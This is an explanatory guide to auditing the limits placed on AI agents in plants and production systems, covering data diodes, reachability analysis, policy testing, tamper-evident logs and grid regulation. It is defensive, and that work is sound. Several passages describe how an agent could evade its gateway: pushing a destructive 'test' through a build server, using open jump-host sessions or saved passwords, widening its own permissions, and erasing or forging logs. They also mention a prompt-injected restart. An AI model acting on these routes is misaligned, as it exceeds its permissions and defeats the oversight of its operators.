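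The agent might study a month of exported data and propose a better pressure schedule for an engineer to review, while a conventional controller or a small model handles the minute-to-minute adjustments. If a company still wants the agent in the control loop, it can first run the agent without a path into the control network and compare its proposed set points with what the operators did. This adds no safety risk, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the agent's choices. The agencies recommend testing first on dedicated infrastructure, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant.

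### AI in suppliers' products

A plant may acquire AI without setting out to build an agent. The agencies report that suppliers increasingly put AI into their devices, that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work, and that future ones are likely to help with engineering and with modifying control. A permanent connection to the supplier's cloud would defeat a one-way design. The agencies don't certify products or prescribe technical limits that suppliers have to build in. They advise buyers to negotiate several points, each of which also applies to an industrial agent:

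| What to ask the supplier for | Why it matters for an agent |
|---|---|
| A full description of the AI features, in the contract | An undisclosed feature might open outside connections or alter engineering work |
| A list of software components, and where the model runs | The plant's data may leave the country or reach a third company |
| Operation on site, or without a constant connection | The plant can keep its one-way boundary |
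| A switch, under the operator's control, for each AI feature | Staff can return to conventional operation |
| Notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | Staff can turn the feature off before it causes harm |
| Rules on the use of plant data for training | Sensitive measurements may persist in a model |

The network determines what a product can do, regardless of what its contract says it should do. For example, an MCP connector for SCADA software reopens an inbound path if it runs on the SCADA server and waits for requests from the office, even if all its tools only read data. A flaw in the connector could then expose the server. It is safer to run the connector beside the historian in the DMZ, where the same tools can read the copy of the data. If the connector includes a tool that writes set points, the buyer should remove that tool or route its requests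 to the plant's own limiting program.

Security software that needs updates from its supplier poses a similar problem. CISA recommends a staging server in the DMZ that downloads the updates and passes them on, so the protected computers never contact the supplier directly. A plant could handle updates to an AI model the same way, after testing each one.

### The costs of one-way export

The agent always works with old data. How old depends on the intervals at which each system passes values on. In an illustrative plant, SCADA might collect a reading every 5 seconds, the historian store it every 10, the gateway send a batch every 60, and the second historian take 15 to load it. In the worst case, the agent sees a value that is 90 seconds old:

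```
age = 5 + 10 + 60 + 15 = 90 seconds
```

A 90-second delay in the data makes no difference to a forecast of bearing wear over three weeks, but it matters if someone asks the agent whether a tank is about to overflow. If the level is rising by 4 centimetres a minute, the actual level will be 6 centimetres higher than the agent reports.

The export can also fail unnoticed. No acknowledgement crosses a diode, so the sending side cannot detect that the receiving side has lost a batch. The copy might then show the same pressure for an hour, and the agent might describe the pump as stable. Numbering the batches lets the receiving side detect a gap, and a regular test signal shows that the link still works. The API should return the time of each reading and not present an old value as current. The agent also can't get a measurement that isn't exported. An engineer has to add it at the source,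 which may take a change request.

The largest loss from using a data diode is remote repair. An agent that finds a wrongly configured PLC cannot correct it through the diode, and neither can the supplier's engineer. *Data diode*, a glossary entry from the OT training company Fortiphyd, notes that diodes are not always practical where a site needs remote access. NCSC advises companies to check whether their support contracts allow a switch from remote support to site visits. If a pumping station is several hours away, relying on a visit may mean a long interruption.

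However, the diode can help in an emergency. A plant that suspects an intruder may have to cut its connections to the office, but NCSC says it may be able to leave a hardware-enforced outward link open. The agent and operators elsewhere could then keep receiving measurements while the rest of the site is isolated.

Many plants will keep a jump host for remote engineers alongside the one-way export. CISA recommends making it the only entry point for remote access, with multifactor authentication, continuous monitoring and, ideally, recorded sessions and time limits. The jump host is also the most likely way for an agent to get back into the control network. If an engineer runs a coding agent on the laptop used for maintenance sessions, the agent may be able to use an open session or read a saved password. NCSC advises that the device used to administer a system should be at least as trusted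 as the system itself. An engineer should therefore connect to the jump host from a dedicated computer that runs no agent.

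## How is such a design audited?

An auditor of an agent's limits has four things to find out, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does any route avoid the gateway? | A map of all connections and credentials, and a search for other paths |
| Do the rules say what their authors intended? | An owner, a reason and an expiry date for each entry, and automated analysis |
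| Do the rules work? | Forbidden calls sent from the agent's own environment |
| Can someone reconstruct past actions? | Gateway logs that match the records of the database or plant |

### Does any route avoid the gateway?

Reachability analysis treats the design as a graph. An arrow from one system to another means that whoever controls the first can make the second do something. Suppose a coding agent at a shop works in this environment:

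```
agent            → gateway
agent            → code repository
gateway          → tool server
tool server      → production database
code repository  → build server
build server     → production database
```

The shop's design documents show only the path through the gateway and the tool server. But the agent can also push code to the repository, and the build server runs the tests in any code pushed there. Years ago, somebody gave the build server the password to the production database so that it could update the tables at each release.

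To look for a bypass, the auditor deletes the gateway from the graph and follows the remaining arrows from the agent:

| Step | System reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | Code repository |
| 2 | Build server |
| 3 | Production database |

The search reaches the database, so the agent could write a "test" that deletes a live table, and no gateway rule would apply. The shop could give the build server a test database instead, and let a separate release machine update the live tables using only code that an engineer has approved. The auditor would then mark the arrow to the release machine as needing approval and check that the agent cannot approve its own code.

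The arrows show influence, which can run against the direction of a network connection. For example, a build server often opens a connection to the repository to fetch code, but the agent's code travels from the repository to the build server. A search that followed only the firewall's rules for outgoing connections would stop at the repository and miss the build server.

Some paths go through the gateway without a useful check. If the agent pushes code with a gateway tool, deleting the gateway cuts that path, so the search does not flag it. But the gateway may check only that the agent is allowed to open a pull request, and the build server may run the code before anyone reviews it. The auditor therefore also has to check what each permitted call triggers downstream.

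The audit has to search for paths from the agent to the management API, the backups and the log store, as well as to the database. At PocketOS, the dangerous path ran from a file the agent could read to Railway's management API.

An auditor can map the possible connections between systems using firewall configurations, cloud permissions, build settings and a search of files for credentials. Omitting a connection makes the audit result look better than it is, so the auditor should compare the map with flow logs, which record which machines connected to each other. If a logged connection is missing from the map, the map is incomplete. Flow logs don't include routes that nobody has used yet, so the auditor should also try to open forbidden connections from the agent's environment.

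### Do the rules say what their authors intended?

An allowlist tends to grow, because people add entries when something breaks and rarely remove them. A review goes through it line by line. In this invented example, only the first entry passes:

| Entry | Owner | Reason | Expiry | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's exact hostname | Platform team | The agent needs the model | Review in March | Keep |
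| `*.amazonaws.com` | A contractor who has left | "Fix timeout" | None | Replace with exact hosts |
| Old reporting server | Finance | Data migration in 2025 | Passed | Delete |

An allowlist entry's owner can say whether the agent still needs it. For an agent's cloud permissions, Podala Narasimha makes the platform team the owner, because an agent that can edit its own section of the cluster might otherwise widen its permissions by changing a label there. The recorded reason lets a reviewer judge whether the entry is broader than necessary, and the expiry date makes somebody check again whether it is needed. Ideally, the software removes expired entries automatically.

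Reading works for thirty entries but not for several hundred rules that interact. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies, can search all possible calls for one that breaks a stated requirement. Suppose a shop's checkout service needs at least five copies:

```
rule:         allow scaling if copies ≠ 0 and copies ≤ 50
requirement:  checkout never has fewer than 5 copies
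question:     can copies be ≠ 0, ≤ 50 and < 5?
answer:       yes, for example copies = 1
```

The rule accounted for zero but overlooked one to four. Tests might have missed those values too, but the solver covers every number. It can also compare two sets of rules, for instance by searching for a call that the gateway refuses but the Kubernetes API server would accept. Podala Narasimha lists inconsistency between the overlapping rules in his design as a remaining risk.

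The solver can check a rule only against requirements that someone has written down, such as that checkout needs five copies. It also analyses only the written policy, so it cannot detect that the gateway has loaded an older version or that the tool server converts the text `"0"` to a number.

### Do the rules work?

The direct test is to send calls that the design should refuse. The auditor sends them from the agent's own environment with the agent's own credentials, since an administrator's laptop may have different routes and rights. A set of tests for the designs described so far could include:

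- a direct connection to the production database
- a request to scale a service to zero, once as a number and once as text
- an approved call with one argument changed afterwards
- a lookup of another customer's order
- any call while the policy engine is switched off, which should fail

The test set also needs calls that the gateway should permit, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass a test made only of forbidden calls. The auditor should also check the reason for each refusal. If the gateway refused a call to scale to zero only because the test's login had expired, the rule against scaling to zero has not been tested.

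#### The rule of three

Suppose the gateway correctly refuses 300 forbidden calls out of 300. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each call independently has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of no failures in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

When 300 calls produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the failure rate. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 calls without a failure would happen at most about one time in twenty.

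| Calls without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bound of 1% may be too high for a busy system. If an agent made 10,000 forbidden calls of this kind in a year, up to 100 could get through and still be within the bound.

The calls also have to be independent and drawn from the kind of call the auditor wants to make a claim about. Ordinary policy software returns the same answer to the same call, so sending one call 300 times is a single trial. The auditor could instead generate 300 calls with different services, arguments and users. Repeating a call is informative only if the decision is partly random, for example because a language model helps make it.

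The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. 300 random trials would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one call in a million, but an attacker who learns of it can use it every time. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that checks agents' tokens. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the acceptance rate for such tokens at 0.0015%. But in another test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the program the token belonged to. The researchers, who work for a company that sells agent security, had assumed that attackers could not do this. An auditor would have to check that assumption separately.

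#### Testing the tests

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) studies a program that allows Linux commands, refuses them, or sends them to a person for review. The program decided all 61 cases in a fixed table correctly. That result is hard to interpret on its own, because whoever writes the rules can tune them to a known table.

So Jing deliberately introduced 50 defects into the gate, one at a time, and reran the tests, a technique called mutation testing. The tests caught 46 of the defects and missed four:

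- The list of privileged tools lacked `su`, a command for switching to another user's account.
- The gate applied the wrong rule where one protected folder lay inside another.
- The gate did not follow links when it worked out which file the user had named.
- The gate ignored a signal that one command would affect several files. Whether the tests caught this depended on which files were on the test machine.

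An auditor can check a gateway's tests by deleting a rule from a copy of its policy, such as the rule against zero replicas, and running the tests again. If they all still pass, no test depends on that rule, and the original clean result was not evidence that the rule works.

Jing also ran 65 test scripts with and without the gate. 25 scripts had an effect that the policy forbade when run without the gate, but none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing set the gate to block everything it would otherwise have sent to a person, it also blocked all eight harmless scripts, mostly because it could not interpret their comment lines. A test that included no harmless scripts would have missed this problem.

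Two faults that Jing found also suggest how to test a gateway. At one stage, a command with broken syntax gave the gate no target to check, so the gate did not refuse it. A test suite should include malformed requests. Later, the score on the fixed table fell from 61 to 59 because earlier runs had altered the test machine, so an auditor should restore the environment before each run and record its state.

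The study is a single-author preprint about shell commands. An API gateway receives a named tool with separate arguments, which is easier to interpret than a line of shell code, so tests of a gateway might miss fewer defects or different ones. Those tests could probably also produce a perfect score while leaving some rules untested, because that depends on how people choose test cases.

### Can someone reconstruct past actions?

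Suppose customers could not pay for two minutes early one morning, and the shop wants to know whether its agent was responsible. The gateway's record of the relevant call might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 03:14:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Trace number | 7c41 | Which records belong to the same task |
| Agent and model version | `ops-agent-2`, version 5.1 | Which software made the call |
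| Requester | Alert service | On whose authority |
| Tool and arguments | `restart_service`, checkout, production | The exact request |
| Policy version and rule | Version 212, "production restarts need approval" | Why the gateway decided as it did |
| Decision and approver | Ask, then approved by the engineer on duty at 03:15:32 | Who accepted the risk |
| Credential number | 8830 | Which key to revoke if necessary |
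| Result | Restart accepted at 03:15:34 | Whether anything changed |

The investigation can then work backwards:

1. The cluster's own log shows that a tool server restarted checkout at 03:15:34, under trace number 7c41.
2. The gateway's record for 7c41 identifies the agent, the alert and the engineer.
3. The stored input to the model shows the error messages the agent had read. If one of them contained an instruction to restart checkout, this could have been a prompt injection.
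4. The auditor loads version 212 of the policy, submits the same call and confirms that it again requires approval.

Given the same input, the policy engine will make the same decision again but the model might not, so the log has to record what the model received and returned. This record shows what the agent read and did, but usually not why the model chose a restart. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can complicate regulatory audits.

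Their December 2025 principles for operational technology contain several pieces of advice on logging:

- Give the AI system an identity in the logs that differs from ordinary user and machine identities.
- Keep flow logs and access logs for the AI system, and track outgoing data by device and identity.
- Record the system's inputs and outputs with their times.

If an agent had no identity of its own and changed a set point through an engineer's account, the change would look like the engineer's work. Tracking outgoing data by identity matters when several agents share a server, because the server's address alone would not show which agent sent a file.

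The log should hold the credential's number and never the credential itself. It should also mask customers' details, because stored model inputs may contain anything the agent has read. The gateway should log its decision before it forwards a call, then log the result as a second entry. If the gateway crashes between the two entries, the log still shows that a change may have happened.

#### Tamper-evident storage

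An attacker who controls an agent has a reason to alter the log. In Jing's experiment, the log was in a folder that the test scripts could write to. One script emptied it and another added a forged entry. The test program then started a new log and carried on, so 47 entries from that run disappeared without an error message.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. The log stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

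```
hash(1) = H(entry 1)
hash(2) = H(entry 2, hash(1))
hash(3) = H(entry 3, hash(2))
```

If someone changes entry 2 in the log, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash causes a mismatch at entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

An attacker who can rewrite the whole log file could recalculate every hash or delete the most recent entries. The gateway should therefore send the newest hash to a separate system at short intervals, such as every minute. The attacker would then have to alter that system too to hide the change, though entries written since the last hash was sent remain exposed. Because the hash chain only reveals damage, the organisation also needs a copy from which to recover the entries. That copy should be in storage that accepts new records but refuses changes, under an account that neither the agent nor the gateway can use to delete anything.

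Teams that use common agent frameworks may have to build a tamper-evident log themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi checked frameworks against eight security requirements, including a complete, tamper-evident log. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default.

#### Matching two sets of records

A gateway can log only the calls it receives, so an agent that avoids the gateway leaves nothing there. To find such actions, the auditor compares the gateway's log with one kept by the database:

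| Gateway log | Database log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Change | Normal operation |
| Allowed | No change | The call failed, or the database log is incomplete |
| Refused | Change | The refusal did not hold, or the change came another way |
| No entry | Change | Something avoided the gateway, or the gateway lost an entry |

Suppose the database recorded 1,204 changes by the agent's account on one day and the gateway allowed 1,201. The three extra changes need an explanation, even if each looks harmless. Comparing totals is not enough, because a missing entry and a failed call could cancel out. The auditor can use the trace number to match each change individually, if the tool server passes the number on to the database.

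This comparison covers only the agent's account. In the shop with the build server, a malicious test would have used the build server's account to change the data. The auditor should therefore check every account that can change the data and establish which system should have authorised each change.

A plant can compare the requests that its set point program accepted with the values in the historian. If the program raised the pressure from 3.2 to 3.9 bar in seven steps, the historian should show those steps at about the same times. An eighth change might be an operator's adjustment, which should appear in the operator's log. If it isn't there, someone may have reached the controller by another route.

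### Which rules are binding?

The strictest binding rules on this subject cover the North American power grid. Under Part 1.3 of CIP-005-7, a reliability standard written by NERC, a company must set inbound and outbound permissions at the boundary of its more important control networks, record the reason for each and deny all other access by default. The standard doesn't require an owner or an expiry date for each permission.

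According to MRO, one of the regional organisations that audit compliance, the rule applies to each network interface through which traffic crosses the boundary. Syring writes in *Defining Electronic Access Points and Related Inbound Outbound Access Permissions* that some companies control inbound traffic at one interface and outbound traffic at another, which could break the rule because each interface needs both controls. If a company names a whole firewall as the crossing point, MRO's auditors review every permission on it. They also ask for the full configuration files of the network devices and load them into NP-View, a program that maps a network from such files.

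The federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved a new version, CIP-005-8, in March as part of a package that accommodates virtual machines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the package's effective date as 1 April 2028, but Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives 1 July 2028. The July date fits the official formula, which is the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. CIP-005-7 applies until the new version takes effect, unless a company chooses to switch early.

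The package also lets companies decide for themselves that a device cannot meet a requirement and choose another protection, whereas they currently have to apply for approval. FERC objected that this would remove oversight, and it ordered NERC to set criteria and make companies report each exception they use. Teams can also grant themselves exceptions to an agent's gateway rules, so an auditor should ask for a list of them.

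Default deny at the boundary does not show what happens inside it. NERC's *CIP-015-1* will require companies to monitor traffic within the boundary, detect and evaluate anything unusual, and protect the collected data from unauthorised deletion or change. In *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, Spangenberg suggests looking for commands in DNP3, an industrial protocol, from a computer that should not be sending them. Such commands could come from an agent that had found a way to a controller.

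These duties begin on 1 October 2028, according to Brooks in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. Many companies get two more years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. Companies are required to keep only the data on unusual activity, and only until they have dealt with it. If an agent's misuse looks normal at first, the traffic records may be gone by the time anyone becomes suspicious.

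NERC's board adopted an expanded version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026). Dragos reports that FERC has since approved it. The new version extends monitoring to access-control systems outside the boundary, such as firewalls and authentication gateways. These might include an agent's gateway if it guards a grid control network. But FERC (2025) made clear that the wider scope does not cover a company's whole network, so an agent on the office network could remain out of scope.

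IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Engineers assign each zone a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against well-funded attackers with specialist skills). An assessor then compares the target with what the installed system achieves. Under the standard, a system at level 2 or above should be able to block traffic between zones by default.

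The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that looks up parcels would not count as a safety component, and one that only forecasts pump maintenance probably wouldn't either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

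| Text | Who has to follow it | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-005-7 | Owners and operators of the more important grid control systems | Default deny, with a reason for each permission | In force |
| CIP-015-1 | Mostly the same companies | Monitoring inside the boundary | October 2028, later for many |
| IEC 62443 | Anyone bound by a contract or regulator | Security levels for zones and conduits | No general date |
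| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Automatic logs, kept for six months or more | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| December 2025 principles | Nobody | Separate AI identity, flow logs, input and output records | Advice only |

Most companies that connect an agent to an ordinary production database therefore have none of these duties, although privacy law or a customer's contract may require similar controls.

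### Certificates and working controls

A certificate usually confirms that a control existed when the assessor checked. A firewall with an IEC 62443 product certificate may be able to block all traffic by default, but the plant's engineers could have configured it to let everything through. Audits of an installed system can also rely heavily on documents. For example, CIP-015-1 requires companies to protect monitoring data and accepts documents explaining how they do so as evidence.

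Evidence that the control works comes from using it:

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny on egress | The rule in the configuration | A blocked connection from the agent's environment |
| Approval for restarts | The written policy | A refusal when someone alters an approved call |
| Independent backup | The backup schedule | A restored database that answers a query |
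| Tamper-evident log | The storage settings | An alarm after the auditor changes a test entry |
| Emergency shutdown of an agent | A written procedure | A timed rehearsal |

In Podala Narasimha's design, the shutdown is a single action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its program, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. Rehearsing this shutdown might reveal that a token keeps working for another hour because one tool server does not check for revocation.

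A company cannot test every component it buys, so a supplier's certificate is useful when it shows that an independent laboratory has examined the product. But the company still has to test its own configuration, because the supplier's assessor never saw it.

### Changes between audits

An annual audit can be out of date within a day if a developer adds a host to fix a failed download, a supplier updates an MCP server, or somebody leaves a new token in a file. Each of these can happen without a change to the gateway's rules, so comparing this year's rules with last year's would not reveal all of them.

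The easiest remedy is to automate the checks. Software can repeat the reachability search and the forbidden calls every night and after each change to the rules, the network or the agent's tools. If the approved rules are in version control, it can also compare them with the rules the gateway has loaded. Podala Narasimha recommends using the cluster's logs to learn what each agent normally does, and raising an alert when an agent uses a new kind of operation, enters a new part of the cluster or makes unusually many calls.

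Some problems appear only as a system ages. Jing's gate uses one-time credentials, and each check reads the entire list of those issued so far. A check took about 1 millisecond with 1,000 entries and 218 milliseconds with 100,000. A test on a new installation would not have shown this delay, which might later lead an administrator to switch the check off. An auditor can look for such problems by filling a test copy with several years' worth of records before running the forbidden calls.
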